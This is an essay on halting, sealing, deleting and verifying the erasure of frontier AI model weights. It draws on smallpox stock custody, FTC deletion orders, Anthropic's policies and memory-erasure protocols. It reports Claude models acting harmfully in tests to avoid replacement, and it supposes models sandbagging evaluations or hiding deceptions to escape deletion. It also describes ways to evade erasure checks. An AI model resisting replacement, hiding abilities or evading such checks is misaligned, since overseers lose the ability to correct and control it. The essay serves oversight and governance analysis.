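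A government could evade custody more easily than a company could, by hiding a whole data center. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that Plan A aims to bring at least 98.5% of chips under inspection. Hiding the other 1.5% of a stock the size of OpenAI's would leave about 25,000 chips uninspected, enough to run about 400 copies of a model like Kimi K3. These would be too few to compete with the whole declared industry, but could be enough for a dangerous research programme or a campaign of cyberattacks. Custody would therefore restrain companies more reliably than it would the governments that sign the agreement.

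The other way to get around custody is to retrain the model. The MIRI draft forbids this for large models, but a fixed limit weakens as training methods improve. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would fall below the 10^24 limit in a little over four years. The draft bans research into better training methods for this reason, and it would let the technical body tighten the limits.

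Plan A is more exposed to leaks of algorithmic progress. Its supplement estimates, very roughly, that 67% of this progress would reach secret projects under full transparency, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed facilities they could not leave. The AI Futures Project accepts the leak because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects, and it hopes to limit the damage by slowing the discovery of new methods. That may be the right choice for AI policy in general, but it means that outsiders would gradually learn to build models like the one in custody.

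## The smallpox virus stocks: destruction, custody and approved research

The longest trial of international custody has been that of the virus that causes smallpox. Since the 1980s, two government laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have kept the last known stocks, and the World Health Organization (WHO) has supervised what they do with them. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, recommended that the laboratories destroy the virus. *Research with variola virus after smallpox eradication* (Moss and Smith, 2021) reports that the Assembly has delayed the destruction but never revoked the recommendation.

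### How the stocks came together

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Laboratories still had samples, any of which could have started a new outbreak, so WHO asked the laboratories to destroy them or send them to an approved centre. Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov (2022) report in *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* that 75 laboratories stored the virus in 1975 and only two did by 1984. These were the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow, which handed its collection in 1994 to VECTOR, a research centre in Siberia.

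At first, few experts wanted to keep even these stocks. Before a WHO committee met in 1986, one of its members consulted about 60 virologists in 21 countries, and only five thought the virus should be kept indefinitely. The committee concluded that cloned pieces of the virus's DNA, which can't infect anyone, would be enough for future work. In 1990 it called for the stocks to be destroyed within three years, but wanted scientists to sequence the virus's genome first so that the information would survive. Russian researchers finished the first complete sequence in 1992.

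### The destruction dates

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1990 | WHO's expert committee calls for destruction by 31 December 1993 |
| 1994 | The committee proposes 30 June 1995 |
| 1996 | The Assembly sets 30 June 1999, subject to a further decision |
| 1999 | The Assembly lets the laboratories keep the virus until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | The Assembly extends this with no end date |
| 2007 | The Assembly orders a review and puts off the question until 2011 |
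| 2011 | The Assembly puts it off for three more years |
| 2014 | The Assembly postpones a decision again |
| 2024 | The Assembly endorses keeping the virus, with a review due by 2029 |

The WHO report *Smallpox eradication* (1999) describes a survey of WHO's 191 member states, in which 74 of the 79 that replied favoured destroying the virus, one opposed it and four were undecided. The experts had unanimously favoured destruction in 1994, but in January 1999 five of the nine wanted the virus destroyed that year, two wanted to review the question in five years, and two wanted to keep it.

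The 2002 resolution made the biggest difference. Under the resolution, set out in WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2002), the Assembly would propose a new destruction date once research results "allow consensus to be reached". A large majority was no longer enough to set a date, and the two countries with the virus could prevent one by continuing to disagree. In 2011 they backed a plan to postpone discussion for five years. Iran led the opposition, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Can Keep Smallpox* (2011), and the Assembly settled on three years.

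By 2014, one of WHO's two smallpox advisory committees supported destroying the virus stocks and the other opposed it, so the World Health Assembly set up a third, according to a summary of a *Nature* report published by KFF, a health policy organisation.

### The rules for research and inspection

WHO set up its Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research in 1999 (variola is the smallpox virus). Only the two laboratories may propose work with the live virus. The committee, or a smaller group that includes specialists, debates each proposal, and WHO then refuses permission or grants it for a stated purpose and period. The laboratories report their results every year and can ask for an extension if a project isn't finished. The main permitted purposes are developing better tests, vaccines and drugs.

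Some research on the virus is banned altogether. *World Health Assembly votes not to destroy smallpox virus* (Tanne, 2005) reported that the Assembly was considering whether to let scientists genetically manipulate fragments of the virus. Two years later, the Assembly banned genetic engineering of the virus. The present rules, in WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), also forbid making live virus from DNA and bar any laboratory other than the two that keep the stocks from holding more than 20% of the virus's genetic material. These are recommendations that each country is supposed to write into its own rules.

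WHO is supposed to inspect both sites every two years. Its teams include outside experts, and staff from the Russian and American laboratories observe the inspections of each other's sites. The inspectors check security, equipment, training and emergency plans at the two known sites, which is much easier than looking for samples elsewhere.

The inspection schedule has slipped. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap of more than four and a half years. Covid-19 probably explains part of it. The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). Encouragingly, WHO inspectors still spent a week at CDC that spring and, according to WHO (2026), found nothing that needed immediate correction. The arrangement has so far continued after one of the two countries it depends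 on left WHO, but only because that country still lets the inspectors in.

### What the research achieved, and why it never ended

The research has been useful. Scientists have sequenced about 50 samples of the virus and used the sequences to develop sensitive tests. In 2018 US regulators approved tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox, and they later approved a second, brincidofovir. Safer vaccines also reached the market. When mpox, a related disease, spread around the world in 2022, some countries used these products against it.

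Some of this benefit would probably have come without the live smallpox virus, though how much is less clear. The vaccines are based on vaccinia, a different virus. According to WHO, by October 2014 neither drug needed further animal research with live smallpox virus for the US regulator's review.

Several people thought the research was nearly done by about 2011. Asher's *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (2026) reports that a review WHO commissioned in 2010 concluded that the stocks served no essential public health purpose. Campaigners argued in the People's Health Movement's *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* that the number of projects should therefore have been falling towards zero, and complained that it wasn't. The committee considered 10 projects in 2018 and 12 in 2023.

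The committee came closest to declaring a purpose finished in 2018, when most members thought that developing safer vaccines did not require the live virus, beyond studies already approved. They were divided on whether developing tests required it. Most thought it was still necessary for developing drugs, and they particularly wanted a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat.

The approved drug brincidofovir does work differently, but WHO reported in January 2024 that the committee expected safety concerns to limit its use and wanted more drugs, which it said would not be a short-term task. The committee also recommended work on new vaccines, including mRNA vaccines, and concluded that access to the live virus was still essential for carrying out its recommendations. These recommendations reopened work that most members had considered nearly complete five years earlier.

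The research could have continued in good faith, because the virus that causes mpox was spreading and changing, some patients had developed infections that resisted tecovirimat, and fewer people each year had any immunity to smallpox. But under the 2002 resolution the research was supposed to be "outcome-oriented and time-limited", and the committee has now supervised it for 27 years.

### The forgotten vials

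In June 2014, staff at a US National Institutes of Health facility in Maryland found 16 old vials that were labelled as smallpox or looked as if they might contain it. Six of them, dating from the 1950s, still contained live smallpox virus, including one strain that was new to science.

The vials went to CDC, which tested and sequenced the contents. Staff then destroyed them in front of WHO safety officers, a member of the advisory committee and other witnesses. South Africa's stored fragments of smallpox DNA had been destroyed under the same procedure earlier that year. WHO therefore has a working method for certifying that a particular sample has been destroyed, but the method can't establish that no other sample exists. The US government had helped to lead the effort to gather the stocks, yet for about thirty years its assurance that all its smallpox was in Atlanta was false, and apparently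 nobody knew.

### The horsepox virus

A laboratory can now build some viruses from their genetic sequence, without a sample. In 2016 WHO's committee heard that a Canadian team had done this with horsepox, a relative of smallpox. *Science* reported in 2017 that the team had spent about $100,000, and a journal published the team's paper in January 2018.

The horsepox team were experts with a proper laboratory, so their work doesn't show that anyone with $100,000 could make smallpox. Making it would also break WHO's rules. But experts WHO convened in 2015 had already concluded that re-creating smallpox would become easier and cheaper, and might become possible in small laboratories with poor safety. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2016) reports their view that the risk of smallpox returning had increased.

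The decision to sequence the smallpox virus before destroying it was meant to keep the knowledge and remove the hazard. That was sensible in 1990, but publishing the sequences also gave others much of what they would need to bring the virus back.

### The case for destruction and the case for keeping the virus

Donald Henderson, who led WHO's eradication campaign, wanted to "destroy the virus and be done with it", as quoted in The Independent. The main reason for destroying it is the risk of an accident or theft, since hardly anyone under 45 has been vaccinated. Iran argued in 2011 that scientists could make vaccines and drugs without the live virus. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major*, a medical article from the same year, adds two political reasons. Other states might cite the American and Russian stocks to justify weapons of their own, and without official stocks, any new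 case would have to be a deliberate attack. The vials found three years later undermine the second reason, because a forgotten sample could also cause an outbreak.

Campaigners have also argued that destroying the stocks on the original schedule would have prevented the risk of synthesis. People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication* bases this claim on the premise that nobody had sequenced the virus by 1996, but the Russian team did so in 1992.

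Supporters of keeping the virus say research on it could lead to better drugs and to discoveries nobody can predict. They also argue that destroying the official stocks achieves little if other stocks may exist or if somebody can make new ones. Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, who work at VECTOR, call destruction pointless for these reasons. VECTOR has an obvious interest in keeping the virus, but the argument still deserves a reply on its merits.

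The ability to synthesise smallpox weakens both the case for destroying the stocks and the case for keeping them. If experts can remake the virus, destroying the stocks no longer guarantees that it is gone. Researchers would also lose less from destruction, because governments could authorise them to remake the virus in an emergency. Hidden samples are a reason to have vaccines and drugs ready, but they justify keeping the official stocks only if preparing those vaccines and drugs requires live virus. The case for destruction was stronger in 1993, when destroying the stocks would have achieved more.

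### Where the comparison with weights holds

An honest developer that deletes a model may still forget a backup, just as the National Institutes of Health forgot a box of vials, so a sworn statement that nothing remains can be sincere but wrong. A deletion rule should therefore cover copies found later. It could require the developer to report them at once, let an inspector examine them, and have witnesses watch their destruction. The rule should penalize concealment rather than honest mistakes, because a company that expects a large fine for a forgotten copy has a reason to keep quiet.

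Destroying smallpox stocks or a model's weights also has limited effect, because both can be re-created. The virus's sequence corresponds roughly to a model's training recipe. A regulator that orders a developer to delete the weights but lets it publish the recipe repeats the mistake made with smallpox in the 1990s. Delay matters more for AI. About a quarter of a century passed between the first smallpox sequence and the published synthesis of a related virus, whereas by Barnett's lowest estimate the computing power needed to reproduce a model falls by two thirds in a year.

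The third similarity is that research exemptions continue by default. The smallpox rules set a time limit for each project but not for the programme as a whole, and the virus was kept if no agreement was reached. A safety-research exemption for a halted model could instead end on a fixed date unless the parties agree to extend it. It could also define in advance when the research is finished, for example when researchers have found the cause of a model's deception and tested a repair on two later models. People who neither hold the weights nor do the research should judge whether the work has met that standard. When permission ends, the model should go back into sealed storage, because automatic deletion could destroy it permanently just because a meeting was missed.

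Governments have chosen custody when they couldn't agree on anything else, but that isn't an argument against it. There has been no known escape from either laboratory since WHO began inspecting them, and the practice of bringing the rival's staff along as observers would also suit the proposed custodians of AI models.

### Where it fails

The most obvious difference between a smallpox stock and an AI model is that the model is easier to copy. To increase a stock of smallpox, scientists must grow the virus in living cells inside one of the most secure kinds of laboratory. An employee with a 10-gigabit connection could copy a model the size of Kimi K3 in about 21 minutes, and the original would show no sign of it. WHO could gather smallpox samples from dozens of laboratories because the samples were catalogued physical objects stored in freezers.

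Smallpox that escapes spreads by itself, and each patient infected about five others on average, whereas stolen model weights do nothing until somebody finds the chips to run them. Regulators who monitor computing power therefore get a second chance to stop the model from being used, which they would not have with a hidden vial of smallpox.

The virus is only an object of study, so WHO's committee can control the work by approving a dozen projects. A company can also use a halted model to do research, with thousands of tasks a day, and could even have it write the progress reports that the company uses to ask for an extension. Rules like WHO's would suit a few planned experiments on a sealed model, but no committee could review everyday use this way.

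Finally, the smallpox virus is not a commercial product, while an AI model often is. Most laboratories gave up their samples once the disease was gone and the virus was worth little to them, yet two governments have kept theirs for more than thirty years after the first destruction date. A developer asked to give up its best model could lose billions in revenue, so it will probably resist much harder. A commercial model loses most of its value once better ones are on sale, and its owner may then give it up quite willingly, but a long training halt would delay that.

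## Deleting a model: US orders and Anthropic's two policies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, has ordered several companies to delete AI models built on data the companies had no right to use. None of these models was close to the frontier. Anthropic once promised to delete a frontier model on safety grounds if it couldn't protect the weights. It dropped that promise after making another, to preserve most of its models.

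### The FTC's orders

*The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the practice to the FTC's case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had deceptively collected Facebook users' data through an app. The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 required the company to delete the data and any work product that came even partly from it, including "any algorithms or equations". The company had ten days from the date the order took effect to do this, and 30 days to swear that it had complied. It also had to name everyone it had shared the data with, or anything made from the data.

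The order may have had little effect. Cambridge Analytica did not contest it, and the company had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 (Research Live, 2019). However, the FTC also required Aleksandr Kogan, who developed the app, and Alexander Nix, the company's former chief executive, to destroy algorithms derived from the data.

The second case, in 2021, involved a working business, Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about when it would apply face recognition to their photos, and had falsely promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to delete those people's photos and videos within 30 days. Within 90 days, it also had to delete the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent and all "models or algorithms developed in whole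 or in part" from users' biometric data.

Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury, and to file a compliance report after a year. The FTC could demand further records at ten days' notice, interview staff who agreed, and pose as a customer. At a privacy group's request, the FTC (2021) promised to publish the compliance report with confidential parts removed. It couldn't fine Everalbum, because the law allowed no civil penalty for a first offence.

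According to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021), earlier FTC orders let companies keep their algorithms even when they had to delete the underlying data. Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, said that the agency routinely takes back money that companies earn by deceiving customers, and that the same principle could apply to what they build from people's data.

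Two more settlements followed the same pattern. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million over a weight-management app for children, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) reports. They also had to delete any models they had developed with data the FTC said they had obtained improperly.

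In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled an FTC case about facial recognition in its shops. It had 45 days to delete customers' photos and videos, according to HIPAA Journal. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* reports that Rite Aid also had to delete any data, models or algorithms derived from the images, and that it may not use facial recognition for five years. The FTC also made the company tell third parties to delete what they had.

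All four orders cover models derived from data. An order about a halted frontier model would also have to cover models derived from other models, and the FTC's wording varies in how well it does this. If Everalbum had trained a second model only on the outputs of the first, it could have argued that it had not used anyone's biometric data to develop it. The Cambridge Analytica order leaves less room for that argument, because it covers any information that originated even partly from the data, and a model's outputs are information.

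### How far the orders apply to a frontier model

The FTC's cases show that a regulator can write a deletion order covering more than one file and get companies to accept it. They are weak evidence that a regulator could enforce such an order against a company determined to resist, because three of the companies settled and the fourth didn't respond. Wilf-Townsend found in 2025 that no court had yet ruled on the remedy and that no statute specifically provided for it. The FTC relied on its general powers to correct wrongs.

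Those powers are poorly suited to a halted model. The FTC orders deletion to stop a company profiting from wrongdoing, but a developer whose model reaches a trigger may not have broken any law. The FTC's test also doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is. A harmless model trained on a few unlawful photographs would qualify for deletion, but a model that could design biological weapons would not if all its training data was lawful.

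Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule and argues that it could be grossly disproportionate for very large models. A company might lose a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars because of a small amount of data that contributed almost nothing to it. Wilf-Townsend wants courts to consider how culpable the company was, how much each side stood to lose, and whether a narrower remedy would work. A court that weighed these factors for a halted model would probably order the company to seal the weights first, since sealing removes most of the danger at much less cost.

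A copyright case against Anthropic gives some idea of what happens when the defendant is a frontier developer. Under a settlement proposed in 2025, Anthropic would keep its models but pay authors $1.5 billion. It would also delete two libraries of pirated books, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of the final judgment. Andrews reports in *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion* that the company would also certify that it never used the pirated data in any model it released commercially.

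A regulator could still borrow parts of the FTC's orders, such as the exception for evidence. Everalbum could keep anything that a court, a law or a government agency required it to keep, as long as it described the material to the FTC and swore, within 30 days of the duty ending, that it had deleted the material. If a halted model had broken into someone's computers, investigators would need a similar exception.

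Andrews reports another exception: Ring, a maker of home cameras, had to delete whatever it had made from improperly used recordings unless this was technically infeasible. This exception would be riskier to copy, because a frontier developer with copies of a model on thousands of servers could easily claim that deletion was infeasible.

The deadlines are also too long. Everalbum had 90 days to delete its models, and the order did not forbid it to use them in the meantime. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a company using a model that doubles its research speed would make 3.6 months of progress in that time (2 × 0.6 × 3), even with frontier training halted. The company could also use the model to generate enough output to train a replacement. An order to delete a frontier model should therefore ban all use from the first day, except for approved tests, and allow the remaining time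 for finding copies.

Finally, the FTC restricted the use of data as well as ordering the models deleted. Cambridge Analytica could never use the data again, and Everalbum needed users' consent before training on their faces, so neither company could lawfully rebuild the same model immediately. A developer that deletes a halted frontier model normally still has everything it needs to make another.

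### Anthropic's clause on deleting weights

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025, had an explicit rule for models that the company couldn't protect. The policy linked levels of ability to sets of precautions called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). For example, a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon needed the ASL-3 precautions. So did the weights of a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

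If Anthropic couldn't immediately put in place the ASL-3 precautions a model needed, it would first look for a temporary substitute that gave the same assurance. For security, one example in the policy was storing the weights in an isolated network used for nothing else. If no substitute was good enough and the problem was misuse by customers, Anthropic would withdraw the model and could bring it back later. If the problem was theft, the policy was to "delete model weights." Anthropic expected to need such measures only rarely.

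The ASL-3 security standard covered criminals, terrorists, activists, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by states. It excluded sophisticated insiders and state hackers who specifically targeted Anthropic, so the rule let Anthropic keep weights that a determined government might steal. The rule also referred only to ASL-3, although Anthropic expected more dangerous models, including those that dramatically sped up AI development, to need stricter precautions. It set no deadline for deletion and did not mention checkpoints, derived models or outside confirmation.

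Even so, the rule is a rare example of a company deciding in advance what to do with the model as well as with its successors. The same section barred Anthropic from training another model of comparable or greater ability until it had met the security standard. There is no public sign that Anthropic ever deleted a model under the rule, and the company later introduced the ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the section containing the clause from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, has no rule on deleting weights either. It recommends that all frontier developers make a strong argument that theft of their weights would not make a catastrophe much more likely, but Anthropic does not promise to do this unilaterally. In some circumstances the company commits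 to delaying development and deployment, which would leave the weights in place. This applies, for example, if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research and can't yet show that catastrophic risk is contained.

Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because it found lists of specific controls too rigid for future models. Its other reason was the risk of stopping while careless rivals carry on, which applies better to pausing than to deleting a model. Both make a company lose ground to its rivals, but deletion also keeps the model away from thieves, who may be more reckless than any rival.

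### The promise to preserve weights

While the deletion clause was still in force, Anthropic also promised to preserve model weights. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, covers every model it has released to the public and all future models "deployed for significant internal use". The promise lasts at least as long as the company does and has no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous.

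Haggstrom shares three of Anthropic's four reasons for keeping old models: their value to users, their value to researchers and, most speculatively, their possible welfare. The fourth is safety. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they had no other way to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but it too behaved worrisomely when the fictional scenario left it no other option.

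Anthropic also interviews a model before retiring it and records any preferences it has about the development of later models, but doesn't promise to act on them. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

The two policies overlapped for 16 weeks, and a model could have fallen under both, for example if staff had used it heavily for a month before tests revealed that it could help people make biological weapons. If Anthropic had then been unable to secure the weights, the safety policy would have required it to delete them, while the other policy would have required it to keep them. The safety policy should surely have taken priority, since Anthropic wrote it to prevent catastrophes. This conflict was unlikely because Anthropic already had its ASL-3 protections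 in place by then.

Since February 2026 there has been no such conflict, because only the promise to preserve weights remains. That promise almost certainly covers Claude Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic never released it generally, because Anthropic's staff came to use it heavily. They began using it on 24 February 2026, the day the rewritten policy took effect. Anthropic could still delete such a model, since its safety policy allows precautions beyond those it lists, but doing so would break a public promise.

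The promise does not cover a model that Anthropic has neither released nor used significantly. A company with such a promise therefore has an extra reason to test a model thoroughly before its staff start relying on it, while it can still delete the model without breaking the promise. A better solution would be to add an exception for weights that the company can't protect, which would have no drawbacks unless it was needed.

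### Arguments for destruction

Deleting a model protects against theft more completely than sealing it does. A sealed model has to be guarded without fail for as long as it is dangerous, perhaps through changes of staff, owners and government. Deletion also prevents a government from seizing the model, and prevents misuse by authorised people who might have access to a sealed one.

Deletion also removes the temptation to resume work on the model. A company that seals its best model may reconsider many times, such as when a rival releases a model, after a bad quarter or under a new chief executive. Company policies are not designed to withstand these pressures. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and it had removed the deletion clause nine months after version 2.2 took effect. A promise to keep a model sealed could be dropped in the same way.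 A later policy change cannot restore a deleted model, although the company may then decide to train another.

Haggstrom adds that a capable model might deliberately hide its abilities in tests. This strengthens the case for deletion, because a model dangerous enough to cause a halt may have other dangerous abilities that nobody has found, and its guards would then underestimate the harm it could do.

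### Arguments against it

A false alarm is a serious problem if the response is irreversible. The evidence against Fable 5 looked weak from the start, and the US government reversed its restrictions on access 18 days after imposing them. It could not have done this if it had ordered the model's deletion instead. This is a reason not to delete a model quickly, though a weaker one once several independent tests agree.

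Deletion also destroys evidence. The developer would still have logs, test results and transcripts, but nobody could study the halted model itself. An interview like those Anthropic conducts would be a poor substitute, particularly if the model's fault was dishonesty. The smallpox researchers could sequence the virus before destroying it and keep the knowledge without the live organism. Developers cannot do the same with a model, because a complete record of the weights is the model. The study period that Haggstrom's reader suggested would reduce this loss but prolong the risk of theft.

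A third objection is that rivals keep their models. If anyone can already download a comparable model, deleting one company's copy achieves almost nothing. If the company is well ahead, deletion protects the world only until others catch up. Anthropic expected that to take 6 to 12 months for Mythos Preview. The delay could still be valuable if people use it to repair software or prepare for attacks, though they would have to work without the model's help.

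The possible moral status of models is harder to weigh. If a model has interests, deleting its only copy might wrong it in a way that storing it would not, because Anthropic could later run or compensate a stored model. But a sealed model isn't running either, so it is unclear what it would lose by being deleted beyond the chance of being run again. This uncertainty seems a good reason to prefer sealing when both options are about equally safe, but it wouldn't justify keeping weights that might be stolen and used to kill thousands of people.

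Anthropic's concern about models that resist replacement also applies to deletion. If a misaligned model learned that developers delete any model caught deceiving them, it would have more reason to hide its deceptions. Haggstrom rejects this as a reason to preserve weights, arguing that people should never build an AI that they have to appease. That is sound advice about what to build, but it helps little once a company has built such a model. If developers usually sealed dangerous models and rarely deleted them, a model would have less reason to hide, and the policy would cost little.

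### What deletion buys when retraining is possible

A developer that keeps its recipe, training data and chips can rebuild a deleted model, much as scientists built the horsepox virus without a sample. Deletion therefore sets that developer back by at most the time and cost of a new training run.

Suppose the original run took 90 days and cost $300 million. At Barnett's lowest estimate, the computing power needed to match it falls by two-thirds each year. If that continues during the halt, and time and cost fall in proportion, a developer with the same chips would need the following time and money.

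| Time since deletion | Length of a new run | Cost of a new run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | $300 million |
| 6 months | 52 days | $173 million |
| 1 year | 30 days | $100 million |
| 2 years | 10 days | $33 million |
| 3 years | 3 days | $11 million |

At Barnett's highest estimate, a factor of 60 a year, the new run would take a day and a half if it started a year after deletion. Retraining time would fall more slowly if the halt also slowed research. Surviving files would shorten retraining immediately. If the developer had kept a checkpoint from four fifths of the way through the original run, it could resume the day after deletion and finish in 18 days. If it had kept the base model, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-6.1 Astra, it would have to repeat only the later stages of training.

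Unsealing a model, by comparison, might take an afternoon. Deletion therefore delays the developer about three months longer than sealing at first, and a few days longer by the third year. Deletion is much better as protection against outside thieves than as a restraint on the developer, because a thief who could have run a stolen copy on 64 chips would instead need the recipe, the data and a huge cluster.

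Deleting a sealed model costs the developer mainly the price of rebuilding it later, since a sealed model earns no revenue. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. As a rough estimate, if rebuilding costs $300 million and a theft could cause $300 billion of damage, deletion is worth the money if it lowers the chance of such a theft by more than 0.1 percentage points. This estimate assumes that the thief couldn't get a similar model elsewhere, and it leaves out the lost evidence, which could matter more than the money. The reduction could easily be below 0.1 points for a well-guarded offline copy, but it would probably be much larger for a company that had just found intruders in its network.

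Deletion only makes the developer pay for training twice unless the new run is also prevented. A training halt temporarily prevents it, and is easier to enforce than a ban on hidden copies, because a copy fits on a small drive while a large training run occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks. If every copy is gone, inspectors can concentrate on the big data centers. When the halt ends, the developer can rebuild the deleted model unless another rule forbids it.

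Anthropic's old policy had a sensible version of that rule. It measured "comparable" ability by effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as computing power. A run that used less computing power but produced an equally capable model would therefore also have had to stop, even if it fell below a fixed limit like those in the MIRI draft. To apply such a rule after deleting a model, a developer would need to keep its test scores for comparison.

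Under that policy, the ban on retraining would have ended once Anthropic could protect the weights. Deletion would have given the company time to improve its security, and it could then have trained a similar model, though it would have had to pay for a second run. This is a reasonable use of deletion when a model's main danger is theft. Deletion would not be enough for a model that deceived its developers, because a new run with the same recipe might well reproduce the fault, and the developer would have destroyed the best evidence of its cause.

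## Proving that weights were deleted or sealed

The companies that the FTC ordered to delete models had to swear that they had. A rival government, or a regulator that suspected a developer of lying, would want stronger evidence. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a proposal for monitoring data centers, puts the price of a 28-terabyte hard drive at about €500. One such drive would hold 14 copies, at about €36 each. Even perfect proof that a particular machine is empty wouldn't rule out a copy on a drive stored elsewhere.

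Copying also leaves no mark on the original. *Proving Erasure* (2019) concludes that a server holding ordinary data therefore can't prove that it kept no backup. It describes a way around this for data that the owner stores in a quantum encoding, but that wouldn't help with a halted model, because the developer has had the weights as ordinary data from the start. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists among the challenges of checking AI agreements that negative claims are harder to prove than to disprove. However many empty drives inspectors find, they can't rule out a hidden copy somewhere else.

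Inspectors can establish that a particular machine is empty or that a particular file is locked, but they have to rely on indirect signs to judge whether other copies exist.

### Filling a memory to prove that it is empty

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a way to remotely remove malware from cheap sensors. The inspecting computer, called the verifier, makes the device fill its memory with other data instead of searching that memory for malware.

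1. The verifier generates random data exactly as large as the device's writable memory and sends it over.
2. The device writes this data over everything it holds.
3. The device sends the data back, and the verifier compares it with the original.

Nobody can compress random data, so a device that kept one kilobyte of its old contents would be one kilobyte short of room for the new data and couldn't return all of it.

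Sending all the random data back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also designed a version in which the device returns only a checksum of the data, computed using the last few bits it receives as a key. A dishonest device could compute an ordinary checksum as the data came in and store none of it, but here it has to keep everything until the key arrives. On a wireless sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and computing the fastest checksum took another 28.

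The verifier can save more time by checking only some blocks of memory, chosen at random. If a device has failed to store 1% of the blocks, 512 checks will catch it about 99.4% of the time. A whole AI model hidden on the device would displace far more of the random data. On a server with 20 terabytes of storage, a 2-terabyte model would displace a tenth of it, and 100 checks would miss the model only about three times in 100,000.

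The proof works only if the verifier knows how much memory the device has. The old contents could survive the test on an added drive that the verifier doesn't know about. Perito and Tsudik accept that no software test can work against modified hardware. They also assume that the device gets no outside help, since an accomplice could store the random data and supply the answers.

Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, relaxed the assumption that the device has no outside help. In one of their protocols, the verifier sends a short seed, and the device uses it to compute a long series of values, many of them dependent on earlier ones, that fill its memory. The verifier then asks for values from random locations and times each reply. A device that has discarded a value takes too long to recompute it, and a distant accomplice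 can't send an answer back in time. Bursuc and colleagues proved this mathematically, on the condition that communication with the accomplice is slow enough. They also note that such protocols are not meant to prevent forensic recovery of faint traces. If only a few drives held a dangerous model, shredding them would prevent such recovery.

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reports the first side-by-side comparison, which tested seven protocols on three cheap microcontrollers. With the best settings, erasing 2 to 8 kilobytes and proving the erasure took 1.3 to 31 seconds. The protocols designed to work even if a distant accomplice helps the device cheat used 71 timed questions and guaranteed the erasure of only 90% of the memory. Raising that to 99% would take hundreds of questions. Leaving 10% unproven hardly matters in 8 kilobytes,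 but on a 20-terabyte server it would leave 2 terabytes, enough to hold the entire model.

### From sensors to AI servers

The company Amodo Design has begun trying this on larger machines. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes its first experiments, which started with a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. The program wiped more than 1,900 of the Pi's 2,000 megabytes of working memory, along with an attached drive. The team then measured how fast a server with Nvidia H200 chips could do the necessary calculations, and used the results to estimate how long a wipe would take on one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system. Wiping the tray's working memory would take about 43 minutes. Wiping its 15 terabytes of disks as well could take more than a day.

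Disks are the bottleneck because they can't sustain their advertised speed. The test drive was supposed to write 4,000 megabytes per second, but it slowed to under 200 after about 12 gigabytes, and filling one terabyte took over an hour and a half.

Every machine's memory has to be full at the same time, or the operator could move the model from one machine to the next ahead of the test. In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya estimates that a server can fetch data from another server's memory in one or two microseconds. Amodo's calculations allow up to a thousand microseconds for a reply, which is too short for a machine to recompute a missing value but long enough to fetch it from another server. Inspectors would have to disconnect the machines from one another or set a much shorter time limit. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody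 has yet shown that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

Some memory also has to stay unwiped, because the machine needs an operating system and drivers to run the test. The Amodo team expects to get this below one gigabyte per machine. But a site with 100,000 chips, at four to a tray, has 25,000 trays. Their unwiped memory could total about 25 terabytes, and an operator could hide the model there in slices of 80 megabytes. Inspectors would need to compare the unwiped memory on each tray with a known copy of the system software.

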